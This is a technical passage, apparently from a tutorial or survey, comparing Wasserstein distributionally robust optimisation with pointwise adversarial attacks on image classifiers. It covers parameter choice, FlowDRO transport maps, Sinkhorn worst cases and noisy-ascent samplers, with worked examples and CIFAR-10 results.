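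We cannot tell from γ alone which experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, moved its digits the most. Cheng and colleagues used γ = 8 in a latent space with 32 coordinates. Xu and colleagues used γ = 1 and γ = 5 in latent spaces with 16 coordinates, and γ = 5 on the 784 raw pixels.

Xu and colleagues also apply several maps in sequence, and the penalty for each map covers only movement from where the previous one stopped. If three maps share a straight move of length D equally, the total penalty is 3 × (D/3)²/(2γ), a third of the penalty for one map making the whole move. Three maps with γ = 10, their setting for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, therefore give a straight move about the same penalty as a single map with γ = 30.

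It is fairer to compare methods by how far they move the inputs. If two methods work in the same space, researchers can match the average squared distance and compare the losses. Across different spaces, dividing the radius by the typical distance between two ordinary inputs helps, but a pixel distance still doesn't mean the same thing as a latent one.

The simplest way to choose γ is to sweep it. The solution for each γ also solves the constrained problem at a corresponding radius δ(γ), so a sweep gives the worst-case risk as a function of δ, and the engineer can pick a point on the curve after looking at the samples. If the radius is already chosen, the engineer can find a matching γ by bisection, because δ(γ) never decreases as γ increases.

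If the loss were linear around each input, γ would equal the target radius divided by the root-mean-square slope of the loss at the original inputs, so this ratio is a good starting value for the search. For the cats, a radius of 0.095 gives 0.55, close to the correct 0.5. A radius of 1.29 gives 7.5, but the correct value is 2.84, because the loss gets much steeper as the inputs move away from their original positions.

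It is also possible to adjust the price during training until the inputs move by the desired amount. Sul, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge*, do this for a different kind of model. A Schrödinger bridge is a random process that carries one distribution to another while steering as little as possible. They train the process to cope with the worst starting distribution whose squared W2 distance from the original one is at most ε. Their algorithm moves the starting samples uphill on the cost and then updates the price λ of a unit of squared distance:

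λ ← λ − ζ(ε − average squared distance moved)

Here ζ is a step size. If the samples have moved farther than the limit allows, the bracket is negative and λ increases; if they have moved less, λ decreases. Since λ corresponds to 1/(2γ), increasing λ lowers γ.

In a 50-epoch run on a two-dimensional task with ε = 12, the relative mismatch between movement and budget stayed below 0.005 at every reported epoch from epoch 25 on. The Lagrange multiplier ended at 3.483 (γ of about 0.144), compared with 3.496 predicted from the optimality conditions. So the update can match a target closely, at least in two dimensions. Sul and colleagues caution that these measurements do not establish that the whole training procedure converges.

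The update can have trouble in two situations, both illustrated by the earlier examples. If the target radius falls in a gap that no γ produces, as with the three cats between 4.84 and 5.81, γ will keep switching between slightly too high and slightly too low. And if the loss keeps curving upward, as the quadratic loss does, a step that pushes γ past 1/ρ makes the samples move away without limit. Such a step is easy to take near the threshold, where raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the radius from 9 to 99.

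Sul and colleagues also have a variant that adds an entropy term to the distance. In its approximate form, each original sample becomes a Gaussian cloud of worst-case samples, so the result has a density even when the reference distribution is a finite dataset. A closed formula then gives the regularisation parameter from the slope of the loss at the original samples, without a search. Like the starting value above, the formula relies on the loss being nearly linear over the distance the samples move.

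Papers write the charge in different ways, so readers have to convert the values before comparing results.

| Paper | Charge for movement | γ in the notation used here | Hard limit | δ in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | W2²/(2γ) | γ | W2 ≤ δ | δ |
| Xu and colleagues, dual form | λW2² | 1/(2λ) | W2 ≤ ε | ε |
| Xu and colleagues, first-order conditions | λW2²/2 | 1/λ | W2 ≤ ε | ε |
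| Zhu and colleagues | λW2²/2 | 1/λ | W2²/2 ≤ δ | √(2δ) |
| Sul and colleagues, Wasserstein version | λW2² | 1/(2λ) | W2² ≤ ε | √ε |

The letter ρ also means different things in different papers. Zhu and colleagues use it for curvature with respect to the model's parameters, and Sul and colleagues use it for the weight of the penalty for missing the target distribution, so neither value can be used in the threshold 1/ρ.

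## How does a worst-case distribution differ from a set of adversarial examples?

The radius δ limits how far inputs move on average, so an opponent who leaves 99% of them in place can move the other 1% ten times as far as δ. Most adversarial examples come from pointwise attacks, which let each input move at most ε, so any distance left unused on one input can't be used to move another farther.

For the three cats at 1, 2 and 3, the best pointwise attack with ε = 1.29 moves each cat 1.29 to the left, to −0.29, 0.71 and 1.71, and raises the risk from 0.163 to 0.472. With δ = 1.29, the opponent can raise the risk to 0.567 by moving the first cat more than 2 units and the third hardly at all.

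### Pointwise attacks as a form of DRO

The results of a pointwise attack also form a worst-case distribution, but for a different distance. The Wasserstein-∞ distance, W∞, measures each plan for moving P onto Q by its longest move (ignoring moves that have probability zero) instead of its average squared move. Between the cats and their badly lit versions at −1, 1 and 3, W∞ is 2, because even the best plan moves one cat by 2 units, whereas W2 was 1.29.

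If the loss has a maximum within ε of every input, then

E_{x∼P}[ max over ‖v − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(v) ] = max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_{v∼Q}[ℓ(v)]

The left side is the average loss after the best pointwise attack. That attack moves no input farther than ε, so the distribution it produces is one of the candidates on the right, and the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, if W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε, some coupling pairs every draw from Q with an ordinary input at most ε away. The loss on the draw can't exceed the highest loss within ε of that input, and averaging over the pairs shows that the risk under Q is at most the left side.

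*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states this equality as a lemma and credits it to Staib and Jegelka. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves a version with labels, using a distance that acts like W∞ on the inputs and becomes infinite if any label changes, so an opponent may alter a picture of a cat but may not relabel it as a dog. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses optimal transport, to derive central limit theorems for adversarial training.

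The substantive difference between a worst-case distribution and a set of adversarial examples is which distance limits the attacker. The contrast between whole distributions and single points is partly a matter of wording. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) puts both threats in one family of distances, W_p, with p = ∞ for the pointwise threat and p = 2 for the distributional one.

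The choice between W∞ and W2 also affects computation. In *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) note that finding the best pointwise attack on a network with ReLU layers is NP-hard, and that replacing W∞ with W2 gives a more tractable problem. The W2 problem is easier because it penalizes movement, which removes competing peaks when γ is below 1/ρ. A hard limit on movement adds no curvature inside the ball, so every local peak of the loss remains.

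### Which attack does more harm?

Xu and colleagues proved that the W2 opponent does at least as much harm as the pointwise one when both have the same radius. Their Proposition 5.1 has a short proof. Let T_point be the best pointwise attack with limit δ. It moves every input by at most δ, so

W2(P, T_point#P)² ≤ E_{x∼P} ‖T_point(x) − x‖² ≤ δ²

The distribution T_point#P therefore lies within W2 distance δ of P. The W2 opponent could choose it, so whichever distribution the opponent does choose has at least as high a risk.

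The two attacks can raise the loss by the same amount. With a linear loss a·v, the slope is the same everywhere, so the W2 opponent gains nothing by moving some inputs farther than others, and both attacks move every input by δ in the direction of a.

Both limits must use the same norm in the same space. Many pointwise attacks limit the change in each pixel value, often to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. For the proposition to apply, the W2 radius must then be at least 1.74, over fifty times the per-value limit.

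More importantly, the proposition is about exact optima. A trained network only approximates the best map, and PGD can stop at a local peak, so either could beat the other in practice. The proposition therefore doesn't guarantee the outcome when Xu and colleagues compare their trained maps with PGD on CIFAR-10, and that comparison rests on the measurements alone.

The proposition is also about the loss the opponent maximises, which doesn't have to be the error rate. Suppose both attacks on the cats maximise cross-entropy with a radius of 2.1.

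| | Positions of the cats | Risk | Cats misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise attack | −1.10, −0.10, 0.90 | 0.82 | 2 |
| W2 attack | −2.47, 0.95, 2.78 | 0.98 | 1 |

The W2 attack necessarily achieves the higher risk, but it causes fewer errors because it makes the classifier extremely confident in one wrong answer instead of producing a second one.

### A classifier with one threshold

When the loss counts errors, risk equals the error rate, and the W2 attack has a simple form. Suppose a class of inputs follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier is wrong on any input at or below 0. Its accuracy before any attack is 97.7%.

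As in the earlier error-counting example, an input moves to the boundary only if the penalty, x²/(2γ), is below the gain of 1. The best map therefore moves every input between 0 and √(2γ) and leaves all others where they are. The W2 distance is the root-mean-square movement:

W2² = ∫ from 0 to √(2γ) of x² φ(x − 2) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density. The table compares this attack with the best pointwise attack whose limit equals the same W2 distance.

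| γ | Share of inputs that move | Longest move | W2 | Accuracy, W2 attack | Accuracy, pointwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 1 | 0.25 | 84.1% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 2 | 0.95 | 50.0% | 85.4% |

At γ = 0.5, the pointwise attack can only move inputs across the boundary if they lie within 0.25 of it, and these make up 1.7% of the class. The W2 opponent can move inputs across from up to 1 unit away because it leaves most of the class in place. An input 0.1 from the boundary needs 0.01 units of squared distance to cross, while an input 1 unit away needs a full unit, so the squared distance used for one error at 1 could produce a hundred errors at 0.1.

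Much of the gap between the two accuracy columns, though, comes from how each attack's size is measured. If the pointwise attack has a limit of 1 and stops as soon as an input reaches the boundary, it moves exactly the same inputs to the same places as the W2 attack with γ = 0.5. This attack has size 1 under the pointwise measure, which takes the longest move, and size 0.25 under the W2 measure.

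The same holds for any classifier with an error-counting loss, as long as both attacks use Euclidean distance. The W2 attack with parameter γ and a pointwise attack with limit √(2γ) both make the classifier misclassify the inputs that lie within √(2γ) of a misclassified point, though ties at exactly that distance can go either way. With cross-entropy, the two attacks no longer match, because moving an input farther past the boundary keeps raising the loss.

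A fair comparison must account for whether a pointwise attack moves inputs that it can't turn into errors. At ε = 0.25, an attack that moves only the inputs it can turn into errors has a root-mean-square movement of about 0.02. An attack that pushes every input 0.25 towards the boundary causes the same errors with over twelve times the movement. Xu and colleagues match average movement in their CIFAR-10 experiment, which penalises the second kind of attack for movement that adds no errors.

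### One gradient step at a time

An exact search over destinations is easy when inputs lie on a line, but not for an image classifier. The gradient of a loss that counts errors is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide the search. Practical attacks usually follow the gradient of a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy.

The simplest approximation to the W2 attack treats the loss as linear near x. Maximising ∇ℓ(x)·(v − x) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ) over v gives

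v = x + γ∇ℓ(x)

This explicit Euler step, discussed earlier, is a gradient attack without normalisation. A normalised attack with a Euclidean limit divides the gradient by its length, so it moves every input by the same distance, to x + ε∇ℓ(x)/‖∇ℓ(x)‖. The fast gradient attack keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, so its changes are also equally large whether the loss is steep or nearly flat. Without normalisation, inputs move farther where the loss is steeper.

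For the cats, γ = 2 gives a root-mean-square movement of 0.34, so we can compare the explicit step with a normalised attack that moves each cat by 0.34.

| Reference input | Slope of the loss (absolute value) | Normalised move | Unnormalised move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| **Average loss afterwards** | | **0.220** | **0.233** |

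For a small radius δ, the pointwise attack raises the risk by about δ·E‖∇ℓ(x)‖, which is δ times the mean slope. The W2 attack raises it by about δ·(E‖∇ℓ(x)‖²)^(1/2), which uses the root-mean-square slope instead. The advantage of the W2 attack therefore depends on how unequal the slopes are. It is about 18% for the cats. If 1% of the images had a slope of 1 and the rest had a slope of 0, the W2 attack would raise the risk ten times as fast as the pointwise attack.

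Bai and colleagues use the corresponding result for attacks that measure each image's change by its largest pixel change. In this W2 counterpart of the fast gradient attack, every image still moves in the direction of the gradient's signs, but by a distance proportional to the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

Their stronger attack, W-PGD, repeats this step 20 times and projects the moved images back into the W2 ball. The shared limit makes this awkward in training, where a computer handles one small batch of images at a time. How far one image may move depends on the slopes at all the others, including those outside the batch. Bai and colleagues estimate the overall root-mean-square slope from a random tenth of the training set and give each batch its own radius:

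δ_B = δ × (root-mean-square slope in the batch) / (root-mean-square slope overall)

Batches where the loss is steep get larger radii. If the batches are equal in size and the classifier stays fixed, the squared radii average δ², so the attack as a whole stays within the limit. A pointwise attack doesn't require checking this average across batches.

The choice of loss also matters more under a shared limit. If a pointwise attack keeps pushing an image that is already misclassified, the other images can still move as far as before. Under W2, the same push uses up movement that could have gone to images still classified correctly. In the earlier example with a radius of 2.1, the total squared movement was about 13.2 units, and moving the first cat used 12.1 of them, even though 1 was enough to reach the boundary. An opponent maximizing the number of errors could use 5 units to move the first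 two cats to the boundary and the remaining 8.2 to move 91% of the third cat's probability there. The error rate would then be 97% instead of 33%.

Bai and colleagues avoid this waste with a loss called ReDLR. For a correctly classified image, the loss depends on the correct class's lead over the runner-up, scaled by the gap between the first and third scores. For a misclassified image, the loss is zero, so the attack stops moving an image once it is misclassified. They write that such an attacker will perturb images far from the boundary more aggressively. In the threshold example, that is true only up to a distance of √(2γ), beyond which the attacker leaves the image unchanged.

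### Attackers and changing populations

A limit on how much each input can change suits an attacker whose alterations must each escape notice. If someone doctors a photograph to fool a content filter, leaving a thousand other photographs untouched doesn't help, because a moderator looks at the doctored one. The limit also lets the modeller choose ε small enough that no permitted change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of something else.

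A W2 limit of δ still allows a few inputs to move far. The share that moves farther than t is at most δ²/t². An image that has moved far may no longer match its original label, so the classifier's answer may be correct even though it is counted as an error.

A limit on the average perturbation can describe an attacker who controls many inputs and must divide a fixed total effort among them, or one who faces a monitor that checks only the average drift in the data. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* contrasts distributional threat models of this kind with traditional pointwise attacks, which apply the same limit to every input.

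An average limit usually describes changes in a population better than a pointwise limit does. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera gets wet, some images change a lot and others hardly change. Suppose one photograph in a thousand moves 10 units and the rest don't move. W2 is then at most 0.32, but W∞ can be as high as 10, and a pointwise limit of 10 would allow every photograph to change that much.

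The worst case is a pessimistic model of such a change, because changes in weather or scanners aren't directed at a classifier's decision boundary. In the threshold example, moving the whole class 0.25 towards the boundary gives a W2 distance of 0.25 and an accuracy of 96.0%, while the worst-case distribution at the same distance gives 84.1%. The radius alone doesn't indicate which shift to expect.

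### Methods with similar names

Several methods described with the words "adversarial", "distribution" and "Wasserstein" solve different problems. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) learns a separate distribution of perturbations around each input. Every perturbation must stay within a fixed limit ε, so the method can't perturb one input beyond ε by perturbing another less. It produces many altered versions of each input, whereas a transport map produces one.

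Without further conditions this reduces to an ordinary pointwise attack, because the average loss over a distribution can't exceed the loss at the worst point. The best distribution puts all its probability there. To keep it spread out, Dong and colleagues add a reward for entropy and maximise

E_{u∼p}[ℓ(x + u)] + λH(p)

where u is the perturbation, p its density and H(p) the entropy. If p can be any density inside the limit, the solution is proportional to exp(ℓ(x + u)/λ). It favours harmful perturbations without excluding milder ones, and as λ shrinks it concentrates on the worst. Wang and colleagues reach the same density from the other direction, by adding an entropy penalty to the W∞ problem.

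Dong and colleagues approximate this density in three ways. The first fits a bell-shaped distribution separately for each image and squashes its samples to fit within ε. The second trains a network to output the distribution's parameters for any image, and the third adds random noise to the network's input to allow more complicated shapes. Like a neural transport map, the trained networks don't need a new search for each image, so W2 methods aren't the only ones that are fast on new inputs.

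For 100 test images, the average Euclidean distance between two perturbed versions of the same image was 1.95 with the method that uses an entropy term and 1.56 with PGD started from random points. The two methods had similar attack power, so the entropy term made the perturbed images more varied without making the attack stronger.

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) expresses three existing training methods in terms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). PGD adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images, usually together with the loss on the originals. TRADES penalises the difference between the classifier's predictions for an image and its attacked copy, and MART gives that penalty more weight when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Because these losses use two versions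 of an image, the framework works with triples made up of a copy, the original and the label. Changing the original or the label has infinite transport cost, so only the copy can move.

To recover the standard methods, Bui and colleagues also make it infinitely costly to move the copy farther than ε. Inside the limit the cost c is the ordinary distance, and the dual form of the problem is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[ max over x′ of ( g(x′) − λc(x′, x) ) ] }

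where g is the loss of the training method. Every allowed x′ has c ≤ ε, so λε − λc is never negative and the expression is at least the average of the highest g within the limit. Letting λ go to zero attains that value, which is the pointwise objective. This is a second route from DRO to pointwise attacks, using an unusual cost in place of W∞.

Bui and colleagues' new methods replace the infinite cost beyond ε with one that rises steeply, at a rate of 1/τ. The algorithm adjusts λ during training until the average cost is close to ε. They argue that this lets the attack use global information, whereas a fixed λ uses only information about each image. But the only global information is the value of λ, and once that is set, each image still moves independently of the others. The steep cost also kept the attack close to a pointwise one. At the end of training, 77.9% of pixel changes exceeded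 the old limit, but none exceeded it by more than 10%. Gains in robustness from these methods are therefore weak evidence about attacks that move a few images a long way.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) applies the Wasserstein distance within a single image, where the cost of moving brightness between pixels depends on how far it travels across the picture. W2 DRO instead applies the distance to distributions over whole images, so it moves probability from one image to another.

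In a row of four pixels with one bright pixel at the left end, shifting the bright spot by one place or by three gives the same Euclidean distance from the original, √2, because two pixel values change by 1 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the short shift and 3 for the long one. This makes it a natural way to limit small distortions such as scaling, which can alter many pixel values while moving brightness only a little. The attack is still pointwise, since each image has its own limit. A DRO problem could use the same distance to measure how far whole images move, but the distance would replace ‖T(x) − x‖², and the formulas for γ would have to change.

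## How is the sampler built when the classifier is fixed?

With the classifier fixed, an engineer can look for a worst-case version of an input x by maximising the penalised score

s(v) = ℓ(v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ)

over destinations v. Gradient ascent does this separately for each input. FlowDRO trains a network that sends any input to a destination. Noisy ascent draws the destination at random, so repeated runs give different worst-case versions of the same input.

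### Gradient ascent from each input

The search starts at v₀ = x and repeats the step

v_{k+1} = v_k + η[∇ℓ(v_k) − (v_k − x)/γ]

where η is the step size. The first term in the bracket moves v uphill on the loss, and the second pulls it back towards x. Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues used this search in 2017 to train robust classifiers, and later papers call their method WRM.

With η = γ, the step simplifies to v_{k+1} = x + γ∇ℓ(v_k), an explicit step from x that uses the slope at the latest position. For the cat at 1 with γ = 2, the search moves through 0.46, 0.23, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03 toward the best destination, 0. The remaining distance roughly halves each time because the second derivative of the loss near 0 is about 1/4, and multiplying it by γ gives 1/2.

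When γ is below the threshold 1/ρ, the score has a single peak, and gradient ascent with small enough steps reaches it. Each step uses one gradient of the classifier's loss, so a search of 20 steps takes 20 forward and backward passes. The search requires no prior training, but every new input needs its own search and a label, since cross-entropy depends on the correct class.

When γ is above the threshold, the search can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. With γ = 5, ascent moves a cat at 2.4 to 1.45, where the loss is 0.21 and the score is 0.121. The best destination is −2.01, across the decision boundary, where the loss is 2.13 and the score is 0.191. The same happens to every cat between about 2.34 and 2.5.

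Restarting from random positions helps only if one of them lies on the slope of the better peak. For this cat, that slope begins at 0.43, almost 2 units away. In one dimension, a few random starts will find it, but in a space with thousands of coordinates they may all miss.

### FlowDRO

Xu and colleagues build the map from a neural ordinary differential equation. A network f takes a position and a time and returns a velocity. Each input starts at x(0) = x and moves for one unit of time:

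dx/dt = f(x(t), t; ω), T(x) = x + ∫₀¹ f(x(t), t; ω) dt

Training adjusts the network's weights ω to minimise the average of

−ℓ(T(x)) + ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ)

over the training inputs. This is the penalised objective from before with its sign reversed.

For the quadratic loss ρv²/2 with γρ = 0.1, the best map multiplies every input by 1/0.9, or about 1.111. The velocity f = 0.105x produces this map, because e^0.105 is about 1.111. When f is a neural network, a computer has to approximate its integral over time. Xu and colleagues use the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which divides the time interval into S pieces and evaluates f four times in each. In the quadratic example, a single piece gives the multiplier to about one part in ten million.

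If f is smooth, two different inputs can't end up in the same place, and running the equation backwards recovers x from T(x). The moved inputs therefore have a density whenever P has one. But a flow can only approximate the jumps that appear above the threshold and the collapse onto a sharp peak. Stopping the flow early gives partly moved inputs, which an engineer can use as milder test cases.

Training a flow doesn't remove the problem of local peaks. By the chain rule, the training signal for each input is

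∇ℓ(T(x)) − (T(x) − x)/γ

which is the direction in which pointwise ascent would move T(x). The difference is that all inputs share the same weights. With γ = 5, cats just below 2.34 cross the boundary, and a smooth network may carry the cat at 2.4 across with them. It may also carry across some cats above 2.5 that should have stayed.

Long moves are hard for one network to learn, so Xu and colleagues train several in sequence:

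1. Train the first block, T₁, on the data with parameter γ₁.
2. Freeze it and move every training input through it.
3. Train T₂ on the moved inputs with parameter γ₂, and continue in the same way up to T_K.

The final map applies the blocks in order. Xu and colleagues report that it usually works well to use the same γ for every block or to multiply γ by a constant from one block to the next. Small blocks need less memory than one large network, which allows larger batches. The engineer can also stop adding blocks once the samples are harmful enough.

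Moving N inputs through K blocks of S pieces each takes O(4SKN) evaluations of f. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used three blocks with three pieces each, so moving one image takes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 evaluations. Whether that is faster than computing 20 classifier gradients depends on the sizes of f and the classifier.

Training requires a lot of computation up front. Each CIFAR-10 block trained for 15 epochs. If each epoch covered all 50,000 training images, the three blocks needed 2.25 million classifier gradients, enough to run 20-step searches on 112,500 images. The map saves computation only if more samples than that are needed, and the threshold is even higher when we include the computation for training and running f itself.

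### Three blocks at γ and one block at 3γ

Each block's penalty depends only on movement away from the previous block's output, so K blocks with parameter γ don't give the same map as one block with parameter Kγ.

For the quadratic loss with γρ = 0.1, each block multiplies its inputs by 1/0.9. We can make the same comparison for the cats with γ = 1, starting from the cat at 1.

| Map | Multiplier, quadratic loss | Destination of the cat at 1 |
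|---|---|---|
| One block at 3γ | 1/0.7 = 1.429 | −1.41 |
| Three blocks at γ | 1/0.9³ = 1.372 | −0.38 |
| Continuous gradient ascent for time 3γ | e^0.3 = 1.350 | −0.15 |

Three blocks at γ penalize a straight move about as much as one block at 3γ. But the two setups move points to different places, because each block is trained to optimize only its own step, without accounting for later blocks. A single block can make a move with a high penalty at the start if the loss rises more steeply farther on. As the number of blocks grows and each γ shrinks, the sequence approaches continuous gradient ascent.

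Splitting the move into several blocks can carry inputs a long way while keeping γρ below 1 in each block, so that each block has one best destination for every input. With γρ = 0.5, three blocks multiply the inputs by 8, while a single block at 3γ has no solution because 3γρ is above 1.

The final distribution may not be the worst case for any radius. Suppose the loss is quadratic in two directions, with curvatures of 0.1 and 0.5. Three blocks at γ = 1 multiply the coordinates by 1.372 and 8. No single map matches both multipliers, because it would need γ = 2.71 in the first direction and γ = 1.75 in the second. For standard normal inputs, the risk is only about 0.04% below the highest risk at the same radius. Still, γ no longer identifies a point on the curve of worst-case risk against radius, so an engineer should report how far the inputs moved from their original positions.

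### From Gaussian noise to worst-case inputs

A transport map needs ordinary inputs to move. If there aren't enough, Xu and colleagues suggest training a separate flow, T_gen, that turns standard Gaussian noise Z into ordinary inputs. The composition

T(T_gen(Z))

then produces as many worst-case inputs as the engineer wants. To generate labelled images, they propose giving each class its own Gaussian cluster. A draw from the cluster for cats becomes an ordinary cat and then a worst-case cat, with the same label throughout.

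Errors in the generator carry over to the samples. If T_gen produces blurred cats, the classifier may fail on them before T moves them, so the engineer should measure the loss after each stage. The generator also works with the other two constructions, since pointwise or noisy ascent can start from a generated image as easily as a real one.

### Sinkhorn worst cases

A transport map sends each input to one destination, so an engineer won't see other harmful versions that score almost as well. Wang, Gao and Xie (*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2021) replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost. With this term, the opponent benefits from spreading each input's probability over many destinations.

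In the penalised problem, the opponent chooses a density p around each input x to maximise

E_{v∼p}[s(v)] + βH(p)

where H(p) is the entropy and β sets how much the opponent gains by spreading out. The solution is

p(v | x) ∝ exp( [ℓ(v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ)] / β )

Nearby destinations with high loss are the most likely, but every destination has positive density. The formula resembles the density that Dong and colleagues approximate, except that it penalizes movement instead of setting a hard limit on it.

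For the quadratic loss, p is a Gaussian centred on the earlier best destination, x/(1 − γρ), with variance βγ/(1 − γρ). As β shrinks, p concentrates around that destination. For the cat at 2.4 with γ = 5 and β = 0.05, about 77% of the probability lies across the decision boundary, and the average loss is 1.60. The rest lies on the correct side, around the lower peak where pointwise ascent stopped.

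Wang and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as more plausible than the Wasserstein worst case. That seems reasonable where the Wasserstein worst case would be a short list of altered points, but the entropy term doesn't depend on what real images look like. In directions where the loss is flat, the cloud is Gaussian noise with variance βγ.

Wang and colleagues solve the problem through its dual form, which apart from a constant is

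β · E_{x∼P}[ log E_{z∼N(x, βγI)} e^{ℓ(z)/β} ]

Drawing Gaussian points around each input and averaging e^{ℓ/β} over them yields the worst-case value without a search, but it does not produce the worst-case samples. When β is small, a few rare points dominate the average, so an estimate from a limited number of draws is biased.

### Sampling by noisy ascent

Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, draw from the Sinkhorn worst case directly. (The second paper later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, and neither of its authors worked on FlowDRO.) Both add noise to the ascent step:

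v_{k+1} = v_k + η[∇ℓ(v_k) − (v_k − x)/γ] + √(2ηβ) ξ_k

where ξ_k is a fresh standard normal vector. This is a Langevin algorithm, a standard way to sample from a density when only its slope is available. With small steps and enough time, the distribution of v approaches p(v | x). Setting β to zero removes the noise and gives back WRM.

Noise can carry a particle out of a local peak, but the waiting time grows roughly like exp(depth/β), where depth is the drop in score the particle must cross. For the cat at 2.4, the valley is 0.0075 below the lower peak, so a particle crosses it easily with β = 0.05. With a depth of 1 and the same β, the exponential factor would be e^20, or almost 500 million.

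Wang's convergence theorem has the same limitation. It doesn't require γ to be below 1/ρ, but its bound on the number of steps depends on a constant that can be extremely small. If the loss varies by at most B, the bound contains a factor of e^{12B/β}, which is about 7 × 10²⁰ when B = 1 and β = 0.25. Real runs may need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't show that 20 steps are enough.

To make the search faster, Xu and Zhu add a "birth–death" rule. Their sampler works as follows:

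1. Draw an ordinary input x and place m particles on it, with equal weights.
2. Move each particle by one noisy ascent step.
3. Replace each weight w by w^{1−βη_w} · exp(η_w s(v)), where η_w is a step size for the weights, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. If a particle's weight falls below a minimum, move it to the position of another particle chosen at random and split their combined weight equally.
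5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then use the weighted particles as samples.

Particles with low scores lose weight and restart somewhere better, so the sampler spends less time on poor local peaks. Theory predicts a faster approach to the target only if the particles cover it well enough at the start, and Xu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't check this in their problems. With few particles, the weights may also introduce a bias. For particles that don't move, the weights settle in proportion to exp(s(v)/β). If the positions already follow p, these weights count the density twice and favour the highest peaks too much.

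Xu and Zhu also tried a rejection sampler. It finds the best destination, proposes Gaussian points around it and accepts each with a probability that corrects for the difference from p. If the peak is found exactly, this gives exact samples, but it needs γ < 1/L, and the expected number of proposals can be as high as

((1 + γL)/(1 − γL))^{d/2}

in d dimensions. With γL = 0.1 and the 192 latent coordinates of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder in FlowDRO, this limit is over 200 million. With γ = 1/(Ld) it is only about 3, but then the samples hardly differ from ordinary inputs.

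### Tests of the noisy sampler

The clearest test used two interlocking crescents of points in the plane and a classifier that Xu and Zhu had already trained. They ran each search for 300 steps of size 0.01. Without noise, the particles stayed close to where they started. With noise, many crossed the decision boundary, including some that had started far from it. Their average score fell before it rose, as we would expect if they had to cross a region of lower scores. A variant in which particles repel each other instead of receiving noise was sensitive to its starting positions, and particles that started from the same point ended up bunched together.

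For faces, Xu and Zhu ran the birth–death sampler in a 512-dimensional latent space against a linear gender classifier. With γ = 5 and β = 0.02, the three highest-weight particles produced visibly different faces from the same photograph, while pose and expression mostly stayed the same. They present this as evidence that the sampler finds several plausible worst cases.

This evidence is weaker because the classifier is linear. Its loss changes along only one direction in the latent space, so it can't have separate peaks along the other 511. In those directions, the sampler only adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 per coordinate. The faces differ mainly because of this noise, so their variety doesn't show different ways to fool the classifier. When Xu and Zhu raised the noise too far, the faces lost their structure.

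Each method was also used to generate inputs during classifier training. The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors, averaged over five runs, with and without the strongest Euclidean PGD attack tried.

| Training inputs | Seconds per epoch | Error, no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 19 | 6.4% | 78.3% |
| Pointwise ascent (WRM) | 195 | 6.3% | 71.2% |
| Sinkhorn dual | 85 | 14.1% | 32.0% |
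| Noisy ascent, 8 particles | 711 | 12.1% | 27.7% |
| Noisy ascent with birth–death | 1,022 | 11.1% | 26.7% |

Most of the gain came with the noise, and the birth–death rule added about one percentage point. On handwritten digits, pointwise ascent didn't help against the strongest attack: its error was 29.2%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training. Noisy ascent lowered the error to 21.6%, or 20.8% with birth–death. Tuning γ doesn't explain the gap between pointwise and noisy ascent on the digits. Under a different attack, the birth–death sampler's error at the worst of three values of γ was 10.9%, lower than the 12.9% for pointwise ascent at its best value.

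The CIFAR-10 comparison used the same γ for every method, but the methods still move images by different amounts. With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 for each of the 3,072 pixel values. Even where the loss is flat, this noise moves an image by almost 9 units, while pointwise ascent wouldn't move it at all. The gain in robustness may therefore come mostly from training on noisy images rather than from a better search for peaks in the loss. Training on images with the same amount of plain Gaussian noise would separate the two explanations.

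Wang tried to equalise the movement by tuning each method to move images by at most 4% of their average length. The Sinkhorn method was still more robust than the Wasserstein one on both digits and CIFAR-10. However, the strongest noise in that experiment had a variance of 1 per pixel. If added in full, it would move a 784-pixel digit by about 28 units, the greatest possible length of such an image if its pixels run from 0 to 1. So the samples were either far from the Sinkhorn worst case or far outside the 4% limit. On CIFAR-10, that noise setting reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 10%, no better than guessing.

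### Choosing between the three constructions

| | Pointwise ascent | FlowDRO | Noisy ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before the first sample | None | Training K networks | None |
| Cost per sample | One classifier gradient per step | 4SK evaluations of f | One classifier gradient per step for each particle |
| A new input | Needs a new search and a label | Goes through the trained map | Needs a new search and a label |
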